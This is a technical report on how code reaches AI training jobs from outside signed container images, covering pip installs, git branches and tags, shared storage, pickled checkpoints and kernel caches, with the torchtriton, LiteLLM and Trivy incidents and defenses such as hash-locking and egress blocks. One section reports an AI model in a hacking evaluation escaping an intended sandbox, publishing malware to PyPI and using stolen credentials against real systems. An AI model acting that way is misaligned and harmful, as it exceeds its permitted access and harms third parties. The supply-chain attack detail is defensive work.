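# Code that reaches AI training jobs from outside the signed container image

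## What an image signature covers and what a training job runs besides

Organizations train AI models on clusters, which are groups of networked machines with shared storage and a scheduler. A user submits a training job, and the cluster runs it inside a container, which is a set of processes with its own filesystem, separate from the other jobs on the machine. That filesystem comes from a container image, a package that holds operating system files, a Python installation, GPU libraries and startup settings. Some clusters accept only images that carry a valid signature, so nobody can start a container from an image the organization has not approved.

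The rule works as intended, but it covers less than people tend to assume. A typical training job downloads packages, checks out source code and loads files from shared storage once its container is running, and the signature covers none of this. In this report, "code from outside the image" means anything a job executes that was not in the image when someone signed it.

### Layers, manifests and digests

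The Open Container Initiative (OCI) publishes the standard format for images. Most of an image consists of layers, which are archives of files. The software that unpacks an image starts with an empty directory and applies the layers to it in order. A separate configuration object holds start-up settings such as default arguments and environment variables. A short document called the manifest lists the configuration object and every layer by digest.

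A digest is a cryptographic hash that identifies exact content. OCI defines it as the name of the hash algorithm, a colon, and the encoded hash of the bytes. With SHA-256, the algorithm in normal use, that comes to:

digest(C) = "sha256:" + hex(SHA-256(C))

The hash is 64 characters long whether the content is a one-line file or a 20-gigabyte layer. Anyone who got the hash from a trustworthy source can fetch the content from an untrustworthy one, compute the hash again and compare the two, which will not match if even one byte of the content differs.

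The image's own digest is the hash of its manifest. Changing any file in a layer changes that layer's digest, which changes the manifest and therefore the image's digest. The image's digest thus identifies the exact contents of every file in the image. A tag such as `latest` is a mutable reference, meaning the same name can later point to different content, so Sigstore, an open-source signing project, tells users to sign digests rather than tags.

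### What the signature proves

Sigstore's signing tool is called Cosign. Sigstore's *Cosign Signature Specifications* give the construction in one line:

Sign(sha256(SimpleSigningPayload(sha256(Image Manifest))))

The payload is a small document containing the manifest's digest, a fixed type label and any optional claims the signer adds, such as a timestamp. It also has a field for the image's name, but verifiers ignore it, so the signature applies to the same bytes under any name.

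Checking the signature against a public key shows only that the key's holder signed some payload. The verifier must then open the payload and compare the digest inside with the image's digest. Sigstore's *Cosign Image Signatures* stresses this step. If both checks pass, the verifier knows that the key's holder, or the person or build system named in the signing certificate, signed the digest of this exact image.

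The signer decides what "approved" means. It can mean that a person read the source, or merely that a build server finished without errors. In a Google tutorial that shows the stricter kind of approval, one fictional bank audits a program that another bank wrote and signs the image. Google's access system then releases the first bank's customer data only to a workload whose image carries that signature. The second bank still picks the program's arguments at launch (which city to count customers in, where to write the answer), and the tutorial's access conditions do not cover them. This is harmless for a program that can only count customers, but if the image contained a Python interpreter and the argument were the path of a script, the signature would give little assurance about what code ran.

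Training images are nearly always of that second sort.

### What the admission check receives

The admission check is the cluster's decision, made before a job starts, whether its image and job specification are allowed. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on clusters, the unit of work is a pod: one or more containers with a specification that lists the image, the command to run, the environment variables and the storage to mount. The sequence goes roughly like this:

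1. A user, or a tool working for the user, submits the pod specification.
2. The checking software turns the image's tag into a digest, if the specification did not already give one.
3. It finds the signatures for that digest and tests them against the keys and identities the cluster trusts.
4. It writes the digest into the specification, so that the machine fetches the same bytes that passed. Kyverno, a policy engine for Kubernetes, does this automatically. SUSE, whose admission software can also do it, warns that a tag may no longer match the verified digest.
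5. A machine fetches the image, attaches the mounts and runs the command.

Checks differ in how much of the specification they receive. Kubernetes' *Image Policy API (v1alpha1)* describes the narrowest interface, which gives the checking software each container's image reference, the namespace (a partition of the cluster) and some annotations, but not the command or the mounts. An administrator can configure the software described in Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* to give the pod's specification to a policy, which could refuse an unfamiliar command or an unapproved mount. By default, however, this software checks only namespaces that have opted in, and an administrator can configure it to accept certain images without a signature.

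Even in the strictest configuration, with every namespace covered and the whole specification available, the check examines only the text of the specification. For example, a command in the *Best Practice* guide to unattended jobs from Run:ai, which makes software for sharing GPUs among researchers, starts a stock TensorFlow image, mounts the network directory `/nfs/john`, and runs `./startup.sh` from there. The check can read the names of the directory and the script, but not the script's contents, which are on the network drive. John can rewrite them a minute after admission without altering any field that the check examined. The sample script in the same guide begins with `pip install -r requirements.txt`, and the check cannot inspect the packages this installs because pip has not chosen them yet.

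A training job does not always run the signed start command in the image's configuration. Valohai, a machine learning platform, deliberately replaces it with the job's own commands. On NVIDIA's version of Run:ai, the image's default command runs only if the user doesn't supply another, according to NVIDIA's *Train Models Using a Standard Training Workload*.

### The example job

One job will illustrate all the paths by which outside code arrives. A team is continuing to train a language model. The job's image is signed, the job specification pins the image by digest, and the admission check passes. Then the start script runs pip on a requirements file, checks out branch `main` of the team's repository, and adds a shared directory to Python's import path, the list of places Python looks for modules. The training program downloads a model repository from a public hub and resumes from a checkpoint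 (a saved training state) in object storage. As training starts, a compiler produces GPU kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, and writes them to a cache shared with other jobs.

| Where the code comes from | Who can change it | What makes it run | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages that pip downloads from a package index | The packages' maintainers, anyone who takes over their accounts, the index's operator, anyone who can edit the requirements file | pip runs build code for some packages; Python runs the rest on import | During installation, then at import |
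| Branch `main` of a Git repository | Anyone who can push or merge to `main`, and the Git host's administrators | The start script launches a file from the checkout | Just after the checkout |
| A shared directory on the import path | Every user and job with write access to the directory | An import statement whose module name matches a file there | At any import, including late in the run |
| A model repository on a public hub | The repository's owner, or anyone who takes over the account | The loading library imports Python files that accompany the weights, if the job permits it | When the program builds the model |
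| A checkpoint in object storage | Every user and job that can write to the storage bucket | A deserializer, the program that turns stored bytes back into objects, calls functions the file specifies | On every resume, before the first training step |
| Compiled kernels in a shared cache | Every job that can write to the cache | The compiler's runtime loads a stored kernel instead of compiling a new one | When the program first needs that kernel |

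Everything in the last column happens after admission, and some of it happens more than once. NVIDIA's Run:ai makes training jobs preemptible by default, so the scheduler may interrupt one to give its GPUs to more urgent work. When the example job restarts, its script runs pip and checks out `main` again. Monday's run and Wednesday's run can therefore execute different code, even though the specification and image digest are the same and nobody has submitted anything new.

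### Why teams work this way

Running code from outside the image is normal practice in the field, because large images take a while to rebuild and researchers change things constantly. Kinetic's *Container Images*, the documentation for a tool that runs Python functions on cloud accelerators, puts a fresh build at about 5 to 10 minutes. Installing a short list of packages at start, on an existing base image, takes under a minute once the machine has the image. Someone who changed the dependency file ten times in a day would spend 50 to 100 minutes on builds, and Kinetic recommends installing at start for people who edit it that often. Kinetic keeps the user's own source out of the image and uploads it with each job, whichever kind of image the job uses. Its instructions for custom images include the line "Do not copy your source into the image."

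Other documentation also recommends or accepts keeping code and packages outside the image. Run:ai's *Best Practice* guide to moving onto Docker, from an older set of documents, calls running pip in the startup script best practice and treats code on a shared disk as just as valid as code in the image. Run:ai's guide to unattended jobs justifies leaving packages flexible on the grounds that researchers are not always good at writing the files that define an image. It also recommends saving checkpoints to network storage, because an interrupted job will probably resume on a different machine. Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory, tells its users to keep code in Git and data on mounts rather than including either in images.

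The advice varies. Ray is a framework that spreads Python work over many machines, and its *Best Practices for Storage and Dependencies* separates development from production. For development, it suggests installing packages on a network filesystem or shipping them with the job, and it calls building everything into the image "the highest friction option". For production, it recommends that option, partly because downloading code at start may be less reproducible. This split makes sense for a web service but fits training less well, because a training run is often both an experiment and a production job. Its code may have changed that morning, and the run can occupy hundreds of GPUs for a month.

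### Why code and data do not separate cleanly

A defender cannot reliably sort the job's files into code, which needs review, and data, which does not, because whether a file acts as code depends on the program that reads it. The storage server and the operating system's kernel treat a Python source file as text, but the Python interpreter, an approved binary from the signed image, runs it as a program. Loading a checkpoint, which researchers think of as a large collection of numbers, can call arbitrary functions if the file uses pickle, Python's built-in object storage format.

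Kinetic deliberately uses the fact that a pickle can hold code as well as data. It pickles the user's function and sends it to the cluster, where a small runner program in the container loads and executes it. A storage policy that permits pickled checkpoints as "data" has no obvious way to exclude pickled functions.

Some files contain no instructions but still determine which instructions run. A requirements file is a list of package names, and editing one line brings in a different package. IANA, which registers internet file formats, lists the image manifest as also containing no executable information, but replacing one digest in a manifest replaces a whole layer of programs.

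Formats such as a plain array of floating-point numbers are at the safe end, because the program reading them can do little except copy values into memory, unless it has bugs. The risk from any file therefore depends on what its contents can make the program that opens it do. The file's extension doesn't determine this, and neither does its location, since Run:ai's guidance puts datasets, checkpoints and sometimes source code on the same shared filesystem.

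### Who might exploit this, and for what

A training job is worth attacking because it has access to the model's weights, the training data and credentials. The weights are in memory and in the job's checkpoints, and for a leading developer they may represent most of the project's cost. The training data can include licensed or private material. NVIDIA's submission form lets a user fill environment variables from stored secrets, and any process in a container normally inherits the container's environment, so a package that pip has just installed can read a storage key as easily as the training program can.

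Some attackers reach training jobs without accessing the cluster. They compromise an upstream package, public repository or model on a hub, publish an altered version, and wait for jobs to fetch it. They may not know in advance which organizations' jobs will fetch it.

An employee with write access to internal storage, or an outsider with that employee's password, is closer to the target. This access often looks routine. For example, NYU's *Best Practices* for its research workspace recommend keeping code files on a partition that every user can access, so that colleagues can work on them together. But if other people's jobs import from such a directory, anyone who can save a file there can run code in those jobs with the jobs' credentials.

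The last attacker is a job in the same cluster. A bad package may have taken it over, or it may be running an AI agent (a model that issues commands and edits files without a person approving each step), and that agent may do something its operators did not intend. An agent that writes and runs its own scripts executes code from outside the image by design, so the image's signature does little to constrain it. The job can affect other jobs without breaking out of its container, because its ordinary work requires write access to the kernel cache and the checkpoint bucket. A file it leaves in either place will run, or at least load, inside whichever job reads it next.

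## Packages installed when a job starts

The example job's start script runs `pip install -r requirements.txt`. pip is Python's standard package installer. By default, it fetches packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone with an account can claim an unused name and upload a package under it. PyPI's page for the installer, *pip* (2026), carries a notice that PyPI distributes packages but does not audit them. According to pip's *Secure installs*, pip by default does not check for remote tampering, and it runs arbitrary code from the packages.

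### What pip does, in order

Packages come as wheels or as source distributions. A wheel is an archive of finished files that pip only has to unpack. A source distribution contains source code and instructions for building it, and pip has to run a build program to turn it into a wheel. An install goes through these steps:

1. pip works out which indexes to use from its command line, environment variables and configuration files. Anyone who can edit one of these can send the later steps to a different server. No package code runs yet.
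2. pip looks up the available versions of each package and picks the newest one that fits the requirements file, the Python version and the machine. It reads that version's list of dependencies and repeats the process for each of them, going back to older versions if two requirements conflict. Any name without an exact version can resolve differently from yesterday. Third-party code can also run here, because pip may need to run a source distribution's build program just to learn its dependencies. pip can therefore execute code from a version it goes on to reject.
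3. pip downloads the chosen files. PyPI includes a hash in each download link, which catches corrupted downloads, but whoever controls the index also controls that hash.
4. For each source distribution, pip creates a temporary environment, installs the build tools the package asks for (often one called setuptools), and runs the build program. The build tools are packages too, so this step contains a second, smaller install that the requirements file does not list.
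5. pip copies the finished files into the job's Python environment. Unpacking a wheel runs none of the package's code. That code runs when the training program imports the package, or whenever Python starts if the package includes a startup hook.

In a job that spans several machines, or nodes, each node typically runs the same start script and so installs the packages separately. If a node fails on the third day, its replacement may install newer packages than the other nodes have.

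### Torchtriton and names that two indexes share

Many teams give pip a second index for internal packages or special builds. pip doesn't prioritize one index over another. It pools the packages from all of them and installs the best match, which is usually the highest version number. If a team keeps a package named `acme-dataloader` on its internal index and a stranger uploads a higher version to PyPI under the same name, pip will install the stranger's version. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

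In December 2022, pip installed the wrong package for some users of PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks. PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions it publishes every day, depended on a package named `torchtriton` that PyTorch hosted on its own index. Someone uploaded a different `torchtriton` to PyPI, which didn't require breaking into PyTorch's servers, and pip installed that copy instead. PyTorch told everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux through pip between 25 and 30 December to uninstall it. The stable releases were unaffected.

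The malicious program inside the package ran when code imported `triton`, which PyTorch does not do by default. It read environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, then sent them out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that normally turn a domain name into an address. PyTorch renamed its dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack.

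### The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface. Agent frameworks and similar tools depend on it, so a job can install it even if no one on the team asked for it.

On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its automated build pipeline. Attackers had already pointed Trivy's version tags at malicious code, as Akamai describes, and so gained access to secrets in the pipelines that used it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the exposed secret was an API token, a long-lived credential for uploading releases. The attacker apparently uploaded straight to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source repository, so a review of the repository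 would not have revealed the attack.

Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in `proxy_server.py`, which ran on import. Version 1.82.8 had the same code plus a startup hook, `litellm_init.pth`, which runs whenever Python starts, according to the security company Corgea (2026). A job with 1.82.8 installed could therefore lose its credentials without importing LiteLLM. PyPI reported that the malware ran on install, which is nearly accurate for 1.82.8 because a start script that has just run pip usually starts Python again within seconds. The code looked for cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and environment variables, encrypted what it found, and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

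Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. In *LiteLLM Hack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports over 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. Because PyPI runs the index and carried out the quarantine, its figure is the better basis for planning. *When security scanners become the weapon*, by the security firm Integrity360, puts the quarantine nearly half an hour later than PyPI does.

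The length of the window matters because a cluster's exposure grows in proportion to it:

installs = jobs started per hour × hours of exposure × nodes per job

For a cluster that starts 200 jobs an hour, all of which install LiteLLM without an exact version:

| Exposure window | Installs, one node per job | Installs, eight nodes per job |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 133 | 1,067 |
| 46 minutes | 153 | 1,227 |
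| 2 hours 32 minutes | 507 | 4,053 |

A job that the scheduler interrupts and restarts inside the window counts again. The middle column is the better estimate of how many sets of secrets leaked, because the nodes of one job usually hold the same credentials. The right-hand column is better for estimating how many environments someone has to inspect.

Many installs take whatever version is newest. PyPI compared downloads of the bad versions (about 780 a minute) with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 a minute and estimated that 40 to 50% of installs were unpinned. This estimate is rough because download counts include mirrors and scanners. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the bad versions. A team could therefore pin every package it chose and still get LiteLLM 1.82.8 as a dependency of one of them.

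The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image because, according to LiteLLM, that image pins its dependencies and does not rely on the PyPI packages that the attacker replaced. But LiteLLM warns that anyone who built an image during the attack with an unpinned `pip install litellm` may also be affected. An organization could have signed such an image and kept admitting it for months. *LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a malicious LiteLLM release in October 2026 also reached the Docker registry.

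### A package published by Claude Mythos 5

Attackers can also exploit a package name that doesn't exist on any index. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case in which the attacker was an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had given the model a hacking exercise against a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration.

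During the exercise, the model found setup instructions telling the company's developers to install a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI. It decided to register the name, publish malicious code under it and wait for the target to install it. Getting a PyPI account took most of the session. The model needed an email address, so it looked for a phone number to sign up for one and for money to pay for the number, then used a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

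In July 2026, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic withdrew that view and described the model's conduct as reckless and its reasoning as biased towards treating the internet as simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the session's outputs one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

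The important detail for a training cluster is that the package name was unregistered. A stranger could also register a misspelled name from a requirements file, or the name of a package that exists only on an internal index. According to the later assessment, the exercise's documents described a user who would install the package periodically. A start script also installs its packages every time a job restarts.

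### Exact versions and PyPI's 14-day limit

Writing `litellm==1.82.6` in the requirements file would have kept both bad releases out. Exact versions stop pip from picking up new releases if the file gives them for every package, including indirect dependencies. The command `pip freeze` can produce such a list from a working environment.

Pinning a package to an exact version does not guarantee which code is installed. According to pip's *repeatable-installs.md*, the user still relies on the index and on the certificate authorities that vouch for its identity. A package with the same name and version number on another index can also be a different program.

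A release on PyPI is a collection of files, often one wheel for each platform plus a source distribution. PyPI does not let anyone replace an existing file, but until recently a maintainer, or a thief with the maintainer's token, could add files to a release that was years old. If the added wheel suited the job's machine better than the existing files, pip would choose it, and the job would install new code even if its requirements file had not changed in years.

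PyPI now rejects new files for any release older than 14 days, under a change merged on 8 July 2026. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known attack that worked by adding files to an old release, and suggests that attackers may not have noticed they could. The change had been discussed since 2024 but stalled because some projects added wheels for new Python versions to old releases. Of the 15,000 most popular packages, however, only 56 had published a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release. The limit doesn't protect a release in its first two weeks, and PyPI tells users not to rely on it yet because pip can't confirm that a release is closed.

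### Hashes and lockfiles

Hash-checking mode fixes the content as well as the version. The requirements file lists one or more SHA-256 hashes beside each package, and pip rejects any file that matches none of them. With `--require-hashes`, pip also stops if any package or dependency lacks a hash or an exact version. The hashes must come from the requirements file, because an attacker who controls the index could also change the hashes it supplies. This mode would have stopped the false `torchtriton`, whose contents could not match a hash taken from PyTorch's own package, and it would stop a wheel that someone added to an old release.

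A requirements file works as a lockfile if it lists a version and hash for every package. PyPI stresses that the output of `pip freeze` does not qualify, because it has no hashes. *Secure Installs*, from the machine learning project MLflow, shows a common way to make a lockfile, which is to list the packages the team wants and then run `pip-compile --generate-hashes` to add their dependencies, versions and hashes. Another Python installer, uv, creates lockfiles with `uv lock`.

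Both installers can now read a standard format, `pylock.toml`. According to InfoQ (2026), only uv could install from such a file until pip 26.1 added support in spring 2026. pip's support is still experimental, and PyPA, the group that maintains pip, warns in its *Announcement* of that release that the feature may change a lot or disappear. Willison (2026) tried the companion command, `pip lock`, on two packages and got a 519-line file. A reviewer can use such a file to see which versions changed since last week, but can't tell from the hashes whether the new versions are safe.

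The main limit of lockfiles is that they guarantee a job gets the same files as the person who generated the lockfile, including any bad ones. If a team had regenerated its lockfile at noon UTC on 24 March and accepted the newest LiteLLM, the file would have recorded the hash of a malicious release, and every job would then have had to install that release to pass the hash check. Unless an internal server still had a copy, the team's installs would have failed after PyPI deleted the bad versions, which would at least have drawn attention to the problem.

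Some smaller gaps depend on how the cluster uses pip:

- Whoever can edit the lockfile can change the hashes in it. A lockfile on a shared drive or on branch `main` is only as trustworthy as the people who can write there, whereas a lockfile inside the signed image has the signature's protection.
- pip keeps a cache of wheels it has built from source. When it reuses one in hash-checking mode, it compares the lockfile with the hash of the original source distribution, which it reads from a note stored beside the wheel. If several jobs can write to one pip cache, a job could alter a cached wheel and leave the note as it was.
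- Hashes in a requirements file normally switch the mode on by themselves. PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) of pip 26.2 introduces an option that disables this, so a start script should pass `--require-hashes` explicitly.
- Running `python setup.py develop` on the team's own project, an older way of installing it, downloads anything missing from the lockfile without checking it. pip's documentation recommends `pip install --no-deps -e .` instead.

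### Wheels only, and the tools that build the rest

The option `--only-binary :all:` makes pip refuse source distributions, so no build program runs during the install and pip does not need to fetch build tools. The blog post *Use “pip install” safely* recommends using it with `--require-hashes` and `--no-deps`, which stops pip from adding packages that the requirements file does not list.

Refusing source distributions would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the advisory record for the incident, identifies a malicious `proxy_server.py` in the version 1.82.7 wheel. pip would have unpacked that wheel without running its code, and the malware would have started at the next import.

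Some packages publish no wheel for a given combination of Python, GPU library and machine, so teams make exceptions and build them from source. Each build triggers a second install, for build tools, which the job's package lockfile does not necessarily cover. If a package requires setuptools without specifying a version, pip fetches and runs the newest one, even if the package's own source is hash-checked and has not changed in a year.

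pip has an option for this, `--build-constraint`, which limits the versions of build tools separately. *What's new in pip 26.0* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid a broken release, but it also narrows the opening for a malicious one. Administrators who set up such limits earlier should check that they still work. Since pip 26.2, an ordinary constraints file, including one set through the environment variable `PIP_CONSTRAINT`, no longer affects build environments. A cluster that had pinned setuptools that way lost the pin when it upgraded. A sturdier approach is to build the wheel once, on a separate machine with no training credentials, and give jobs only the finished wheel and its hash.

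### Waiting before accepting a new release

Most of the malicious releases above were available for only hours. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after 2 hours 32 minutes and Telnyx, another package hit in the same campaign, after 3 hours 42 minutes. The Mythos 5 package lasted about an hour. An installer that ignores anything uploaded in the past three days would have skipped all three. pip does this with `--uploaded-prior-to P3D` and uv with its `exclude-newer` setting. GitHub's automatic update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*.

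A waiting period is especially useful when someone generates a lockfile, because it makes a mistake like the one at noon on 24 March much less likely. pip's option also accepts a fixed date. Jobs that use the same date will mostly resolve the same versions, but this isn't guaranteed without hashes.

Waiting works only if someone else installs the package early and finds the malware. Some of those people are ordinary users, and PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users about LiteLLM. But security vendors also run automated scanners, which would still install new packages within minutes if every training cluster waited three days. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 systems that installed the Mythos 5 package within that hour probably belonged to security vendors looking for malicious uploads.

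A three-day wait can be too short. The false `torchtriton` was installable for about five days over Christmas, so the wait would have ended before PyTorch noticed the package. Waiting also delays security fixes, so Dependabot exempts security updates, and PyPI advises teams to pair a waiting period with a scan for known vulnerabilities. An exemption needs approval from a person or support from a reliable advisory, since an attacker can also describe a release as an urgent fix.

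### Internal mirrors

An internal mirror is a package server that the organization runs. If the mirror is pip's only index, jobs don't need to contact PyPI, and the mirror's administrators decide which packages are available. Adding the mirror as an extra index alongside PyPI provides neither benefit and leaves the job open to dependency confusion.

A mirror's protection depends on how packages get into it. Many mirrors fetch a package from PyPI the first time somebody requests it. These save bandwidth, but on 24 March such a mirror would have fetched LiteLLM 1.82.8 like any other client and might have kept serving the file after PyPI deleted it. A mirror that combines internal and public packages in one listing can also reproduce the `torchtriton` problem on the server if it offers a public package under an internal name. Administrators can prevent this by reserving internal names so the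 mirror never looks for them on PyPI.

A curated mirror, which holds only approved packages, is the stronger version. It would have blocked the Mythos 5 package, because a request for an unknown name would have returned an error. But it delays researchers, who may respond by copying packages onto the shared drive, where no package control applies. The mirror also becomes a target for attackers, so jobs should still check hashes when they install from it.

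### Blocked outbound traffic

Blocking a job's internet access forces pip to use the mirror regardless of the start script's settings, and makes stolen data hard to send out. The LiteLLM malware sent stolen data to an outside domain in an ordinary web request, which a list of permitted destinations would have stopped.

Blocking web traffic alone would not have stopped the `torchtriton` malware, which sent data out through DNS. Administrators often leave DNS open because so much software needs it. A cluster also has to block outside DNS servers and restrict which names its own DNS server will look up for jobs, because a lookup can carry data to whoever runs the domain.

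A network block does not stop the malicious code from running. It can still use the connections the job needs for its normal work to read the training data, alter a checkpoint or write to storage that other jobs load from.

Administrators should also test the block from inside a job. In the Mythos 5 exercise, Anthropic and the partner that built the environment both believed it had no internet access. They learned they were wrong only after Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in July, about three months after the earliest incident in its first report.

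## Git branches cloned and scripts fetched at start

After pip finishes, the example job's start script runs `git clone --branch main` on the team's repository and launches a training program from the cloned copy. Git, the version control system most software teams use, keeps a project's files and their history in a repository. Each saved state in that history is a commit.

### How a name becomes a commit

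Git identifies every commit by a hash, usually written as 40 hexadecimal digits. Because hashes are tedious to type, git also keeps names for them. A branch is one of these names, and is little more than a file containing one hash. The Git project's book demonstrates this by creating a branch with a single `echo` command. When someone pushes or merges new work, git replaces the hash in the branch's file.

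A clone of `main` goes like this:

1. The job asks the server for its branches and tags and receives a list of names with their current hashes.
2. Git looks up `main` in that list.
3. Git downloads the commit with that hash, normally along with its history.
4. Git writes the commit's files to disk, and the start script runs one of them.

At most, the admission check inspects the branch name `main` in the job's command, and that name stays the same when somebody merges a credential stealer into the branch. Whoever approves the job therefore approves whatever `main` contains each time the job starts or restarts.

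Tags can be replaced, though they feel safer because people use them to label releases. The same book describes a tag as a reference that "never moves", but the manual for `git tag` documents a `-f` option that replaces one. In that manual, the Git project calls reusing a published tag name "the insane thing", because two people can then both have a "version X" with different contents. A clone that already has the old tag keeps it, but a training container usually starts without a clone, so it gets the new tag every time.

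### Sidecars, pip addresses, submodules and large files

Some clusters leave the cloning to a sidecar, a helper container that runs beside the main one in the same pod. A sidecar such as git-sync checks the branch at regular intervals and updates a directory that the training container reads, so the job's code can change during a run. Python doesn't reread modules it has already imported, but an evaluation program that starts every 5,000 steps will load whatever is in the directory at that moment. git-sync has an option to fetch once and exit, which suits training better.

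A requirements file can also list a git repository's address instead of a package name, optionally followed by a branch, tag or commit hash. pip then clones the repository and runs its build program. Hash-checking mode rejects these lines, even ones with a full commit hash, because pip has no way to hash a repository. A team with one such dependency may well drop `--require-hashes` for the whole file and lose the protection on every other package. Building the wheel in advance, as for other source packages, avoids the problem.

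A submodule is a repository nested inside another. The outer commit records the hash of the inner repository's commit, so an ordinary recursive clone gets the same files every time. But the command `git submodule update --remote` ignores the recorded hash and takes the newest commit on a branch.

Git Large File Storage (LFS) keeps big files, such as datasets, on a separate server. For each big file, the commit contains only a short text file with its size and SHA-256 hash, which the LFS program compares with what it downloads. A job that checks out a fixed commit therefore gets the same big files each time, unless the start script fetches them some other way.

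### A 64-node job that runs two commits

Suppose the example job runs on 64 nodes, and each node clones `main` for itself.

| Time | Event | Commits in use |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The job starts and every node clones `main` | A on 64 nodes |
| Monday 15:20 | A colleague merges commit B, which changes how the data loader shuffles examples | A on 64 nodes |
| Wednesday 02:10 | Node 37 fails with a memory fault | A on 63 nodes |
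| Wednesday 02:25 | A replacement starts from the same signed image and clones `main` | A on 63 nodes, B on one |
| Wednesday 02:30 | Training resumes from the last checkpoint | A on 63 nodes, B on one |

Many training frameworks restart the program on every node when one node changes. This doesn't fix the mismatch, because the 63 surviving containers rerun the copy of A already on their disks.

In a common arrangement, every node shuffles the full list of examples in the same way and takes its own 64th of the result. The new node 37 shuffles differently, so on average 63/64 of its examples also belong to other nodes, and 63/64 of the old node's share goes unread:

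(1/64) × (63/64) ≈ 1.5%

Each full pass over the data now reads about 1.5% of the examples twice and skips another 1.5%. The job doesn't crash, and the loss curve looks normal. If B had instead doubled the weight of one term in the loss, averaging the gradients across nodes would have made that term about 1.6% too strong, which neither commit would do on its own. A change that broke the job outright, such as an extra layer in the model, would be easier to notice.

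Even without an attacker, nobody can reproduce the run, because no single commit describes it. An experiment log that recorded the first node's commit would show A. If the scheduler had restarted the whole job, all 64 nodes would have run B, continuing from a checkpoint that A produced.

The remedy is to look up `main` once, when the user submits the job, and give the resulting commit hash to every node and restart. Researchers can keep typing branch names if the submission tool does the lookup.

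### The Trivy tags of 19 March 2026

Many projects run the security scanner Trivy through `trivy-action`, a component for GitHub's automated build and test service, GitHub Actions. A project names a version tag, and GitHub Actions looks up that tag on each run, much as a start script does.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes an attack on Trivy, the scanner the company develops. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers force-pushed 76 of the 77 version tags in `trivy-action`, making the server accept new targets for existing names. They did the same to all seven tags in a companion component, `setup-trivy`. Projects that had changed nothing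 ran the attackers' code at their next scan.

Each false commit in `trivy-action` contained the latest genuine code with one file altered, a shell script named `entrypoint.sh`. Roughly half of the script's 204 lines stole cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens and other secrets. The rest ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected. The attackers also copied the author, dates and message of the commit each tag had originally pointed to. The forgeries were easy to spot on close inspection because they lacked the originals' signatures, and some were dated 2021 or 2022 but built on a commit from March 2026.

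Aqua Security says it identified and contained the attack by about 20:38 UTC. GitHub's advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), lists the `trivy-action` tags as dangerous until about 05:40 the next morning, about twelve hours after the attack began. Anyone deciding which runs to investigate should use the longer window. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* attributes this attack and the LiteLLM theft five days later to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

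One tag, 0.35.0, was not poisoned. Aqua Security says in one part of its account that the tag already pointed to the commit the attackers were using as their base, and in another that GitHub's immutable releases feature protected it. The advisory gives only the second reason. The feature can also protect a poisoned tag. GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags too, possibly because the attackers had published immutable releases after moving them. The Trivy team later deleted the poisoned tags but could not recreate them under the same names, so it had to publish replacements with a `v` in front.

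### What a full commit hash fixes

Aqua Security tells users to pin the full commit hash instead of a tag. This works because of how git computes hashes. The Git project's design document for replacing SHA-1, git's original hash function, defines the name of any stored object as:

name = SHA-1(type, length, zero byte, content)

Git identifies each file by a hash of its contents. It stores a directory as an object that lists the names and hashes of the directory's files and subdirectories. A commit contains the hash of the top directory, the hashes of its parent commits, the author and the message. A change to any file therefore changes the commit's hash, just as it would change an image's digest. The commit's 40-digit hash identifies every file in the commit and the history that led to it, and git recomputes the hashes from the data it receives.

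The start script should use all 40 digits of the commit hash. People often shorten it to seven digits, which is only 28 bits. An attacker could create a commit with the same first seven digits after about 270 million attempts, a small job for one computer. Git also tries tag names before shortened hashes, so an attacker could instead create a tag with the same name as the shortened hash. `git clone --branch` doesn't accept a hash, so the script has to clone first and then check out the hash, or use the `--revision` option that Git added in version 2.49.

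In February 2017, researchers announced SHAttered, the first pair of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A few weeks later, GitHub (2017) began rejecting content that shows evidence of a collision attack, and git has used a hardened SHA-1 implementation by default since version 2.13.0. The Git project still considers SHA-1 weak and chose SHA-256 as its successor in 2018, but most existing repositories have not switched.

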